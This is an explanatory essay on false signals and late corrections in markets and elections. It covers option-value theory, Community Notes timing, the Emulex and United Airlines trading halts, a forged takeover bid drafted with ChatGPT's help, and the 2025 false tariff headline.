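# False signals, late corrections and decisions that cannot be undone, in markets and elections

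## How a correction can come too late

People in markets, elections and payment systems act on information. A trader reads a headline and sells, a voter hears a recording and switches candidate, and a clerk receives an instruction and sends money. An untrue headline, recording or instruction is a false signal, whether somebody forged it or made a mistake. Most false signals are eventually corrected, but by then some of what people have done because of them cannot be undone.

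An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo, or that people can undo only by losing nearly as much again. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) pointed out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. It is more useful to ask how much of the loss can be recovered. If a bank can claw back a fifth of a stolen sum, four fifths of the transfer was irreversible. A vote cannot be recovered at all, because nobody can pick one voter's paper out of the box.

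### Five moments

A false signal and its correction pass through five moments:

1. The false signal appears.
2. The first people, or programs, act on it.
3. Somebody issues a credible correction.
4. The correction reaches those who are acting.
5. The last chance to undo their acts passes.

Correction latency is the time from the second moment to the fourth. It is easy to stop measuring too early, at the third. An agency that issues a denial has corrected the record, but the people still selling shares may not have seen it.

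The damage depends on both the length of that interval and how fast people irreversibly commit during it. Suppose a false report of a bankruptcy reaches traders at 10.00 and the company's denial reaches them at 10.10. That is a quick correction by most standards, but holders may already have sold millions of pounds' worth of shares at the wrong price. Now suppose a false story about a candidate circulates for ten days and collapses a week before the first postal ballots go out. Every voter who believed it can still change their mind. The difference is that the fifth moment came within seconds of the sale for the trader, but was still a week away for the voter when the story collapsed.

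Correction latency can be measured well on social media because the false post and the correction are both timestamped. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short corrections called Community Notes, and X shows a note publicly only after raters who usually disagree with one another have found it helpful. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, followed 237,677 posts that had attracted notes between October 2022 and June 2024, recording reposts minute by minute for 36 hours. Posts that ended up with a visible note reached half of their 36-hour reposts after 6.25 hours on average, but the note appeared after a median of 18.1 hours and a mean of 61.4, as some took days. Visible notes cut later reposts by 62% on average. The cut was 68% for notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post and 46%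 for notes that took 20 to 24 hours.

Later figures are broadly similar. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, put the average wait for a published note at 26 hours, and only 9% of notes ever reach the public. Professional fact-checkers were slower still during the 2022 midterm elections in the United States, when the median institutional fact-check came out four days after a misleading narrative first appeared. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that successful notes waited a median of 6.2 hours, and a mean of 21.7, between being written and receiving the rating that made them public, and ordinary readers could not see them during that time.

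These are delays in attention, which is a loose proxy for irreversible acts because people can delete a post or reconsider it. But a note that appears in the eighteenth hour doesn't help a reader who sent money in the first hour.

### When waiting pays

Anyone who receives a signal that might be false can act at once or wait. Waiting pays when

Waiting before acting on a signal is better than acting at once when (chance the signal is false) × (chance the wait exposes it) × (loss nobody can recover) > (chance the signal is true) × (loss from delay).

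The left side is the average loss that the wait prevents, and the right side is the average loss from delaying things that turn out to be genuine.

In this example, with invented but plausible figures, a sender receives an instruction to transfer 10,000 pounds. If the instruction is fraudulent and the sender pays, they will never recover 8,000 pounds of the money. Waiting a day has a 60% chance of exposing a fraud, but if the instruction is genuine, it costs 20 pounds in inconvenience and late fees. Whether to wait therefore depends on how likely fraud is.

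| Chance of fraud | Loss the hold prevents, on average | Cost of the hold, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £96.00 | £19.60 | Hold |
| 0.5% | £24.00 | £19.90 | Hold, narrowly |
| 0.1% | £4.80 | £19.98 | Pay now |

Holding a payment breaks even when the chance of fraud is about 0.41%, or one in 241. If a bank held a thousand payments at the 0.1% fraud rate, the delays would cost nearly 20,000 pounds and save an expected 4,800. Holding every payment is therefore a bad policy in this example, but holding only those with a warning sign may be a good one.

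The rule multiplies by both irreversibility and learning, so if either is zero there is no reason to wait. If the bank could recall the full 10,000 pounds next week, a hold today would prevent nothing. A hold would also be useless if nobody telephoned the supplier or looked at the account that day. At a 2% chance of fraud, waiting must have at least a 12% chance of catching the fraud to cover its cost.

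The same arithmetic determines when a hold should end. If a day passes and nothing turns up, the chance of fraud falls from 2% to about 0.8%. If a second day would be as revealing as the first, it is still worth waiting, because the delay costs 20 pounds and prevents about 39 pounds of expected loss. After another quiet day the chance of fraud is about 0.3%, and a third day would prevent less than 16 pounds of expected loss, so the sender should pay. In practice, a second day probably reveals less than the first because the obvious checks are done first, and the hold should then be shorter.

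### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the logic behind this rule in the 1970s, mostly by thinking about forests. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public woodland. He proved that a planner who replaces the uncertain future value of the woods with an average estimate will make irreversible choices more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk.

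Two decades later, one of the two founders of the American version explained the reason with a simple model. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), an owner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what the land is worth in that period if wild, A, and if developed, B. An owner who has already built gets B, while one who has waited can choose whichever is worth more. Waiting therefore gives an expected second-period value of E[max(A, B)], the average of the better outcome. An owner who compares only the averages counts max(E[A], E[B]), the better of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the value of keeping the choice open, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

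*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a textbook example of a forest that is equally likely to turn out precious or ordinary. Keeping it yields 320 in total if it is precious and 60 if it is ordinary, while clearing it later yields 140 in either case. Committing now to keep the forest for ever is therefore worth 190 on average. Waiting a period and then choosing is worth 230. The extra 40 comes entirely from deciding after learning which kind of forest it is, since the owner can then keep a precious one and clear an ordinary one.

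Sending the money corresponds to clearing the forest. A hold keeps both choices open for a day, but as Fisher stressed, it is useful only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it. Delay gains nothing where it will not reduce ignorance, as the OECD chapter notes. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) applied the idea to companies that build factories, arguing that they should commit only once the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of what they would learn by deferring it.

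People seem to grasp some of this without the algebra. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that subjects who expected more information later took less irreversible positions today, as Henry's theory predicts. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but shows that it fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now against benefits later. That exception matters little for a one-day hold on a payment. A more serious complication is that waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on control may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up while governments wait may also be irreversible. Similarly, a voter who waits for a claim to be checked may find the polling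 station closed and lose the chance to vote.

AI researchers have rediscovered the calculation for software agents, programs in which a language model acts on somebody's behalf. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that saved a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent should use the address for a parcel of routine documents but confirm it before sending a valuable item, even though the stored address is the same. The paper also proves that refusal is sometimes the right answer. If the check is imperfect and the stakes are high enough, even a reassuring result leaves too much risk, so the agent should decline without checking. The simple rule for the 10,000-pound transfer omits this case because it assumes that the money is sent if no problem appears during the wait. In a simulated set of tasks, a gate that weighed the stakes in this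 way approved no harmful actions, blocked no safe ones and spent 33.9% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information. In a second environment it spent 21.3% less, but blocked a small number of safe actions and left a small number of tasks undone.

### Why cheap fakes change the sum

Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that courts, banks, newsrooms and election authorities built their routines when certain proofs were hard to fabricate and therefore informative. A familiar voice on the telephone was evidence because few people could imitate it. Synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI makes or alters, has removed much of that difficulty. Convincing false instructions can now be more common without any rise in genuine ones, so a larger share of the convincing instructions that reach a clerk may be false. In the transfer example, a rise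 from one fraud in a thousand to one in two hundred is enough to change the decision from "pay now" to "hold".

Fakes that are easy to produce also make waiting less useful. A day's delay exposes a fraud only if the sender uses it to find a second, independent source. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, point out that one operator can now produce a series of images showing the same face or document, so agreement between them proves little. Knowing a file's provenance, the evidence of where it came from and whether anyone altered it, does not settle the matter either. In one Chinese case they describe, the authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video of a bridge collapse, even though the publisher had labelled it as AI-generated, because the claim was false. They advise holding any consequential action until somebody has checked the claim itself, and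 cite the fake Pentagon explosion of 2023, when the market moved briefly before the official denials took hold.

The effort needed to forge something has fallen faster than the effort needed to check it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about research papers, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. A forged invoice sent to a thousand firms creates the same imbalance. Ferrara adds that, at the fourth moment of the timeline, a public rebuttal may never reach the people who saw the version it rebuts if the forger tailored a different falsehood to each small group.

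It is less certain how much all this has raised the chance of a fake in practice. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its figures for 2025, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses are about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in the headline of HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The true share could well be larger, since victims can report only the fakes they recognised. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the legal blog Inside Privacy, found that deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people) are becoming more realistic and harder to identify, but found little evidence so far that AI-generated content manipulates people at scale. Recorded losses therefore already support a higher estimate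 of the chance of a fake where money is at stake, while the case for elections rests more on what the tools can do.

Scammers also try to make victims commit before they can reconsider. HSToday describes their reliance on pressure, and the FBI's advice to "Take a Beat" asks victims to pause briefly before acting. Institutions have three more formal ways to gain time. A trading halt stops trade in one security or a whole market, on an exchange's order or under an automatic rule. A silence period forbids campaigning, polls or some kinds of content in the hours or days around a vote. A hold deliberately delays the execution of an instruction so that it can be checked. Only the hold has a check built in, so during a halt or a silence period somebody else has to use the time to find out what is true.

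## False company news stopped by a trading halt: Emulex and United Airlines

When trading is halted after a false report about a company, the company's managers are usually best placed to say whether the report is true, because they know whether the chief executive has resigned or the firm has filed for bankruptcy. Nasdaq halted trading in two such cases eight years apart, the first caused by a forgery and the second by an accident. Neither involved AI. Both companies denied the story within an hour of its appearing, and most of the fall in price reversed the same day, but many holders had already sold.

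### Emulex, 25 August 2000

Emulex, a Californian company, made parts that connect computers to storage devices. In mid-August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, sold 3,000 borrowed Emulex shares at about $80 each, a short sale that would make money if the price fell. By 24 August the price had risen above $113 and he was down more than $97,000. Jakob had until recently worked for Internet Wire, a firm that distributes press releases. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2000), alleged in a complaint filed six days after the hoax that on the evening of 24 August he used a college computer and a false name to send Internet Wire a fake Emulex press release.

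Internet Wire issued the press release at 9.30 the next morning. It falsely stated that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its profit as a loss. The share price may have slipped at first, since it had closed at about $113 the day before and stood at $103.94 when the steep fall began. The steep fall came after a news service ran a headline at 10.13. Over the next 16 minutes traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price dropped to $43. Nasdaq stopped trading at 10.29 because Emulex had told it that the release was false.

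A telephone call could have exposed the forgery much earlier. CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000), a report from the same day, notes that the release carried the name and number of a genuine Emulex contact. Internet Wire's policy was to call its clients to verify releases, but its spokesman was not sure anyone had done so this time, and an Emulex executive said nobody had.

When trading resumed that afternoon, the price jumped to $130, well above its opening price. It closed at $105.75, down 6.5% from the previous close.

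### Who lost, and what came back

The SEC put the fall in Emulex's market value at $2.2 billion, and nearly all of it had returned by the evening. That figure is the drop in price multiplied by all of Emulex's shares, about 36 million on the SEC's numbers. Only about 6% of those shares changed hands during the 16 minutes.

The sellers bore the loss. A holder who sold at $50 gave up a share worth $105 by the close, and the buyer gained the difference. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million. If those losses all came from the 2.3 million shares, they averaged about $48 a share, and much of the selling must have happened after the price had fallen far.

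Jakob was among the buyers. Just before the halt he bought back the shares he owed, at a profit of over $54,000. Minutes later he bought another 3,500, which he sold the following Monday for a profit of over $186,000. More than three quarters of his gain came from the rebound, so a quick correction suited him and he had no need to prolong the lie.

A Nasdaq spokesman told CNNfn that SEC rules prohibited the exchange from cancelling trades made before the halt, though investors might be able to renegotiate with their brokers. Cancelling the trades would have harmed buyers, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong.

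The courts recovered very little. Jakob pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud in December 2000 and agreed to pay more than $100 million in restitution, but a judge had found only about $400,000 of his assets to freeze. In the settlement that the SEC (2001) announced the following July, he gave up about $353,000, made up of his profit, the trading loss he had avoided and interest, and paid a penalty of $102,642. The court was to hold the $353,000 for investors in a New York class action and pay it out only if they won. That sum would have covered about a third of 1% of the losses. Unless investors recovered money from somebody other than Jakob, they had almost no way to undo their sales.

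### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

Nobody seems to have intended the United Airlines episode. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pieced it together from press reports. On Sunday 7 September a *Chicago Tribune* article from December 2002, about the bankruptcy of United's parent company, apparently surfaced in a list of popular stories on the website of a Florida newspaper. It had no date that tied it to 2002. A Google News program indexed it, and on Monday an employee of a financial information company came across it while searching for recent bankruptcies. The rest took less than two hours:

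- **10.53** The employee posts a summary and a link on Bloomberg's service for finance professionals. United's shares stand at $11.85.
- **10.57** The price begins to fall steeply.
- **11.00** It reaches its low of $3.00.
- **11.03** A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals.
- **11.07** Nasdaq halts trading, with the price back at about $8.
- **11.16** Bloomberg runs a headline with United's denial.
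- **11.29** Bloomberg publishes a correction explaining that the story dates from 2002.
- **12.14** Bloomberg carries the parent company's statement that the reports are "completely untrue".
- **12.30** Trading resumes near $11.25.

The shares closed at $10.92, which was 11.2% below Friday's close.

The worst of the fall was over within three minutes, before the Bloomberg News headline appeared, so the first sellers must have been acting on the summary or on the falling price. Buyers had reversed more than half of the fall by the time Nasdaq stopped trading, nine minutes before United's denial. Perhaps some of them had noticed that the article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares had opened that morning at around $12. Lei and Li (2010), whose work Carvalho and colleagues describe, found that traders in those minutes used aggressive orders that sweep up shares across several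 markets at once. Trades became more frequent but no larger.

The halt came seven minutes after the low, too late for anyone who had sold at $3 or $4. But it protected holders who would otherwise have sold at $8. Nasdaq kept trading halted for 74 minutes after the first denial, long enough for the correction to reach most people who cared about the shares.

### The week after the correction

To find out whether United's share price returned to normal once everybody knew the story was six years old, Carvalho and colleagues needed to estimate what the price would have been if the article had never resurfaced. Friday's price was a poor guide, because financial markets were volatile in September 2008 and airline shares would have moved anyway.

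They therefore estimated how United's shares usually moved with three other prices: the S&P 500 index of large American companies, an index of the world's airlines, and crude oil. Using 15-minute intervals from March to 5 September 2008, and measuring every return in excess of the short-term interest rate, they obtained roughly:

United's return = a constant + 1.9 × (stock market) + 1.4 × (airlines) − 1.3 × (oil) + an unexplained remainder

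If the market and the airline index each rose by 1% while oil fell by 1%, United's shares would be expected to rise by about 4.6%. Carvalho and colleagues put the actual changes in those three prices from 8 September onwards into the formula. They then added up the expected returns, starting from Friday's close, to estimate the path of the share price without the false story. They drew error bands around this path based on how far United's returns had differed from the formula's in the past.

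The shares stayed more than two standard errors below the expected path for three trading sessions. They returned to within one standard error in the sixth session, on 15 September, and reached the expected price in the seventh. From 9 to 12 September they were on average 19% below the expected price. From 16 to 24 September the average gap was 0.3%.

The formula explains only about 40% of the ordinary variation in United's returns, so it cannot rule out real bad news about the airline that week. But the gap opened within minutes of a known false report and closed within days, and the result held under several changes to the formula, so the false story is by far the most likely cause. An investor who sold at the week's low of $9.12, on 11 September, sold three days after the correction, so a halt does not help them.

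*Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2014), an independent study of the same episode, found that the story took $4.2 billion off the value of airlines and United's suppliers and depressed United's own shares for four days. Its recovery time is shorter than the New York Fed study's because it measured when the price returned to its level before the story, whereas the Fed measured when the price returned to where it would have been by then without the story.

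The two studies report different effects on other airlines because they used different measures. Marshall and colleagues used broad industry indices and found a quick rebound, and the worldwide airline index fell by no more than 2% that morning. Carvalho and colleagues found that American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell by between 25.6% and 31.8% at worst, closed between 2.5% and 5.3% down, and took about a week to reach their expected prices. The collapse of a competitor could have helped United's US rivals, but investors evidently thought it more likely that whatever had ruined United would hurt them too.

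Why the recovery took a week is still unclear. Carvalho and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Scarce trading.** If the scare had driven traders away, the shares would have become harder to sell and therefore cheaper. But the gap between buying and selling prices was close to its average for the year by the next day, and trading volume was, if anything, above normal.
- **Distrust of news.** Investors who doubt the quality of their information may assume the worst. If so, United's returns should have been unusually volatile in the following days, with large falls outweighing large rises. Neither happened. The theory does correctly predict that a risk peculiar to one company can lower its price, so the evidence here is mixed.
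- **The banking crisis.** United had a large financing deal with JPMorgan Chase, which was also demanding collateral from Lehman Brothers in the week before Lehman failed. Investors might have feared for United's cash. Adding bank shares to the formula, however, barely changed the expected price.

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) leave the question open in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?*, a later summary for the bank's blog. They add that a week is a long time for a share price to be wrong, but probably too short to distort companies' investment decisions.

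One episode is weak evidence, but Carvalho and colleagues point to two earlier frauds, involving Emulex and PairGain, in which the share price also closed in the direction the false news had pushed it. Shares in PairGain, a technology company, jumped by more than 30% in April 1999 after an employee posted a fake Bloomberg story about a takeover. They closed 10.3% up, although the hoax had come to light during the day.

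### Why a company's denial made the halts useful

The fall outran the halt in both cases, and by more in the second.

| | Emulex, 2000 | United, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| From the false story's release to the steep fall | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |
| From the start of the steep fall to the halt | 16 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Largest fall, from the price just before | 59% | 75% |
| Closing price against the previous close | −6.5% | −11.2% |

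Nasdaq acted faster in 2008, but trading had sped up even more. A news-based halt takes minutes because somebody has to notice the story, doubt it and contact the exchange. American exchanges later added halts that price moves trigger automatically, without anyone judging the news.

Unlike an ordinary correction, a news halt can stop the damage before the truth has reached every trader. Emulex had to convince only Nasdaq, and trading stopped at 10.29. After that, it mattered little how long the public denial took to spread, provided that it had spread by the time trading resumed.

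The halts also worked because each company could quickly issue a believable denial. Emulex was the supposed author of the release, so nobody could say with more authority whether it was genuine. United knew whether it had filed for bankruptcy, and a filing would have left a court record. Outsiders could check both denials, which would not be possible with every damaging story. Managers who had falsified their accounts would deny it as firmly as honest ones, and a halt of an hour or two would not be long enough to establish the truth.

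If United had in fact gone bankrupt, a halt would have stopped the fastest sellers from selling before others reacted. But their buyers would have taken the losses that the sellers avoided, so traders as a group would have lost little by waiting. Halting one company's shares for an hour is therefore a precaution that does little harm, even when the story has a fair chance of being true.

### A forged takeover bid that never reached the market

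AI did play a part in the Touchstone forgery, a case that ended in a London court in November 2026. Touchstone Exploration produces oil and gas in Trinidad, and its shares trade in Toronto and on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. Christopher Woolcott, a 44-year-old Londoner, bought almost £70,000 worth of the shares between May and November 2024 and then invented a buyer for the company.

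Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports the details prosecutors gave the court. Woolcott wrote to Touchstone as "Simon Jones" of a fictitious private equity firm. He used an AOL address, saying malware had disabled his work email. He offered £154 million, about twice the company's value. To support the offer, he forged a letter from HSBC showing £217 million in an account, and another from an imaginary solicitor at a real law firm. He told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance", downloaded the logos from Google and made up the signatures.

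The paperwork does not seem to have fooled anyone for long. Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought a cash offer at nearly double the share price was "too good to be true". *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the company had already spotted several warning signs when Baay agreed to meet the bidder's representative at a London hotel. Woolcott came himself, using another name and a Boston accent, and pressed for the board to announce the bid.

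The board never announced the bid, so there was no price move to measure and no public denial to time. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, says in *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences relating to fake takeover approach* that Woolcott stood to gain "had the fake takeover bid been announced to the market". He pleaded guilty on 10 September 2026. Two months later he received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). Colliander contrasts this with the five years that the American property investor Jonathan Larmore received for a fake bid for the office company WeWork in 2023, although Larmore made no money from it.

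ChatGPT probably saved Woolcott some effort, but he still needed Touchstone's directors to announce the bid, and they could take as long as they liked to check it. Jakob had avoided this by sending his forgery straight to a distributor. Woolcott planned to bypass the directors too, by leaking the news to a group of Touchstone investors he had joined on the chat service Discord. A leak would have been harder to deny than the Emulex release, because Touchstone really had received an offer. Its directors would have had to tell the market they believed the offer was bogus and show why, though a call to HSBC or the law firm might have given them enough evidence.

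## False headlines that moved whole markets, 2013 to 2026

Emulex and United each knew whether the story about them was true, and Nasdaq could halt trading in that one company's shares while the company denied it. A false report about a government or a war moves the shares of thousands of companies at once, along with bonds, oil and currencies. The people who could deny it may take longer to respond, and outsiders may be unable to check their answer.

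### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on America's trading partners, and share prices fell for days. At about 8.30 the following Monday, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide" and moved on to the countries that were negotiating.

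Less than two hours later, an all-caps headline reported Hassett as saying that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, and CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) traced its spread. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* summarises a third reconstruction, by the Wall Street Journal, and NBC News published a fourth. The four agree on the order of events but not on all the exact times.

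| New York time | Event | Where accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.09 | Share prices begin to climb | The Journal's figures start at 10.08 |
| 10.11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 700 followers, posts the headline | Its owner says trading desks were sending it out at 10.09 |
| 10.13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous X account with about 850,000 followers, posts it | Its owner says they first saw it on X at 10.09 |
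| 10.15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads it out | NBC News: about 10.14 |
| 10.16 | CNBC shows it in a banner | Wealth Professional: by 10.18 |
| 10.19 | The news agency Reuters sends it out, citing CNBC | Wealth Professional and NBC News: 10.20 |
| 10.33 | CNBC's Washington correspondent reports that the White House press secretary calls it "fake news" | |
| 10.38 | A White House account on X denies it | |
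| 12.28 | Reuters withdraws its alert | |

The White House's denial came 24 minutes after prices began to move. The rise had disappeared by 10.41, so the correction took roughly half an hour. Reuters withdrew its report nearly two hours later, which is unlikely to have made much difference to traders.

Nobody has found out who wrote the headline. Prices moved two minutes before the earliest post that reporters could find, so the headline may already have been spreading privately, as Hammer Capital's owner says. CNN notes that shares were recovering from their early lows before the surge. A screenshot of an apparent Goldman Sachs note carrying the headline circulated afterwards, but the bank told NBC News that it had searched its emails and found no evidence that the note was authentic.

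### Circular confirmation

The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, told the Journal that they had looked for the story on the main news wires and found nothing. They traced it to a post by a trading firm and checked share prices. "Given the market movement (+4.5%), I deemed the headline reliable," they wrote. But if traders were buying because of the headline, the rise was not independent evidence that it was true.

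CNBC's anchors saw the same jump in share prices and were searching their screens for a reason. "I think we can go with this headline," said one, Carl Quintanilla, and his colleague David Faber added at once that they were still trying to find its source. An employee who wrongly believed that somebody had confirmed the report then put it in the banner without that caveat. Reuters relied on the banner. When NBC News asked Hammer Capital's owner where the headline had come from, the owner pointed to CNBC and to a Reuters headline published nine minutes after Hammer Capital's own post.

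Corroboration means a second, independent source. Suppose a trader gives a headline an even chance of being true, and a careful newsroom is four times as likely to run a true headline as a false one. One newsroom's report raises the chance to 80%. A second newsroom's report raises it to 94% if that newsroom checked the story for itself, but the chance stays at 80% if it copied the first. If the first newsroom copied an anonymous account, the chance stays at 50%, however many outlets repeat the headline.

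Prices are harder to discount, because they often do contain information. D'Errico, Stefani and colleagues (2013), in *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation*, modelled a market of traders who each hold an opinion of what a share will be worth and put more or less trust in one another's opinions. In their model:

(1 + interest rate) × today's price = average opinion of tomorrow's value − a premium for risk

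A trader who treats a price rise as evidence is relying on the average opinion of other traders. That is sensible when the others have investigated independently, but unreliable when they have all read the same post, and even more so when they are also watching the price.

At 10.14 the market news site ForexLive warned that the headline was "everywhere" but that its source was unclear. After the first mentions on air, CNBC's reporters said repeatedly that the White House had not confirmed it. The media law scholar Jane Kirtley told Czopek that news organisations should have obtained a response from the White House before publishing, which for CNBC would have meant waiting 18 minutes.

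The harm done by CNBC and Reuters is less clear than their critics suggest. If the figure given by the owner of Walter Bloomberg is right, shares had risen 4.5% before CNBC mentioned the headline. By the Journal's figures, the rise was over by 10.18, before Reuters had published anything. CNBC may have added to the rise, but the Reuters alert could at most have delayed the fall.

### An 8% swing and $2.4 trillion

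Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* describes a swing of 8% in about half an hour. Fortune (2025) reports a rise of over 7% in the S&P 500. The higher figure fits a move from the index's opening level, 4.7% below Friday's close, to 3.4% above that close. Some of that recovery came before the headline, so the headline probably caused a rise of less than 8%.

Dow Jones Market Data estimated that the companies in the index gained $2.4 trillion in market value between 10.08 and 10.18 and lost $2.5 trillion by 10.41. Like the $2.2 billion for Emulex, these sums include every share, even though the great majority were not being traded. An investor who held the same shares throughout ended up with about as much as they had at the start.

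How much money traders wrongly gain or lose depends on how much they trade at the false prices. Suppose that one share in a thousand in a $40 trillion market is sold during a false rally at a price 3% too high. Buyers have then overpaid by $1.2 billion, a two-thousandth of $2.4 trillion, and sellers have gained the same amount. The loss is large for the buyers, but total wealth is unchanged.

### The pause that came two days later

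Shortly after 1 p.m. on Wednesday 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day pause that cut the country-by-country tariffs to 10%, except for China, whose rate went up to 125%. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day.

The White House had denied any such plan on Monday and Tuesday. Yet Sherman (2025) reports in *Flip flop* that Trump, when asked about the decision, said he had been thinking about a pause "over the last few days". If so, the headline may have been close to what Trump was thinking when his staff called it fake. It was still a false signal, because Hassett had not said it and nobody who passed it on had evidence for it.

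This correction was weaker than United's in 2008, because anybody could look for a bankruptcy filing, but no record exists of what a president is considering. The president can also change his mind, and a government negotiating over trade has reasons to deny that it is about to give way. The denial established that Hassett had announced nothing, but it was weak evidence about whether the tariffs would go ahead.

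Traders who believed the denial did not necessarily do better than those who ignored it. Someone who bought at Monday's peak, 3.4% above Friday's close, and held the shares until Wednesday evening made money, because the shares did not fall more than 5% on Tuesday. Someone who bought at the same price but sold as soon as the White House denied the report took a loss and missed the later rise.

### Three other false reports

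People wrote and spread the tariff headline, apparently without AI, but programs that scan headlines for trading signals probably did some of the buying. Of the three comparable cases below, only the Pentagon image looks synthetic.

| | Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Pentagon image, 2023 | Tariff headline, 2025 | Tanker post, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Hackers using a real news agency's account | Unknown | Misread interview | Mistake by a US government department |
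| Made with AI? | No | Probably | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Price move | S&P 500 down about 1% | S&P 500 down 0.2% to 0.3% | S&P 500 up 7% to 8% | Part of a 19% fall in US crude oil |
| Official denial | After 4 minutes | After more than 20 minutes | After 24 minutes | The same afternoon |
| Prices back | After about 5 minutes | After 5 to 7 minutes | After about 32 minutes | Only in part |

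**The hacked tweet.** At 1.07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. D'Errico and colleagues count about 4,000 retweets in under a minute. The agency issued a correction at 1.12, and Jamaica Observer's *Stocks briefly drop on fake bomb tweet* (2013) reports that shares, bonds and oil were back near their old prices by about 1.13. Ferrara (2015), in *Manipulation and abuse on social media*, writes that the crash erased $136 billion and calls the economic loss devastating, but this treats a temporary fall in market value as money lost. The S&P 500 finished the day up 1%.

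**The Pentagon image.** On 22 May 2023 a picture of black smoke beside a large building, said to show an explosion near the Pentagon, spread from Facebook to Twitter. The account Walter Bloomberg, which helped spread the tariff headline two years later, repeated the claim at 10.06, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* (2023). The Indian channel Republic TV broadcast it, relying on a tweet by RT, Russia's state network. In CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid said the building and fence had structural mistakes typical of AI images, but nobody has identified who made the picture.

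The S&P 500 was back above its previous close by 10.11. The fire department's denial came just before 10.30 (PolitiFact, 2023), so the recovery did not depend on it. Outsiders had already identified the picture as a fake. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) quotes Nick Waters, of the investigative group Bellingcat, who pointed out that the fence melted into the crowd barriers and that there were no other pictures or witnesses. A real explosion beside the Pentagon on a Monday morning would have produced hundreds of pictures and witnesses, so checking for them would work even on a flawless fake.

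That probably explains much of the difference in speed between these two hoaxes and the tariff headline. Journalists work at the White House and thousands of people can see the Pentagon, whereas in April 2025 everyone had to wait for a handful of officials to respond.

In March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and hardly any tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 10 March the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted on X that the US Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait. Traders sold oil because they thought the strait might reopen. The post disappeared within minutes, and the White House said that no escort had taken place. Wright later blamed a "miscommunication in our department", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous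 Tanker Post* (2026).

Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, links Wright's post to a plunge of as much as 19% in West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark crude. That figure covers the whole fall from Monday's settlement price to Tuesday's low of $76.73. Prices were already falling when Wright posted, since Bloomberg Law's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) reports that they "extended declines" afterwards. Trump had said the day before that the war was nearly complete. The benchmark settled 12% lower, just above $83, by which time the post was known to be wrong.

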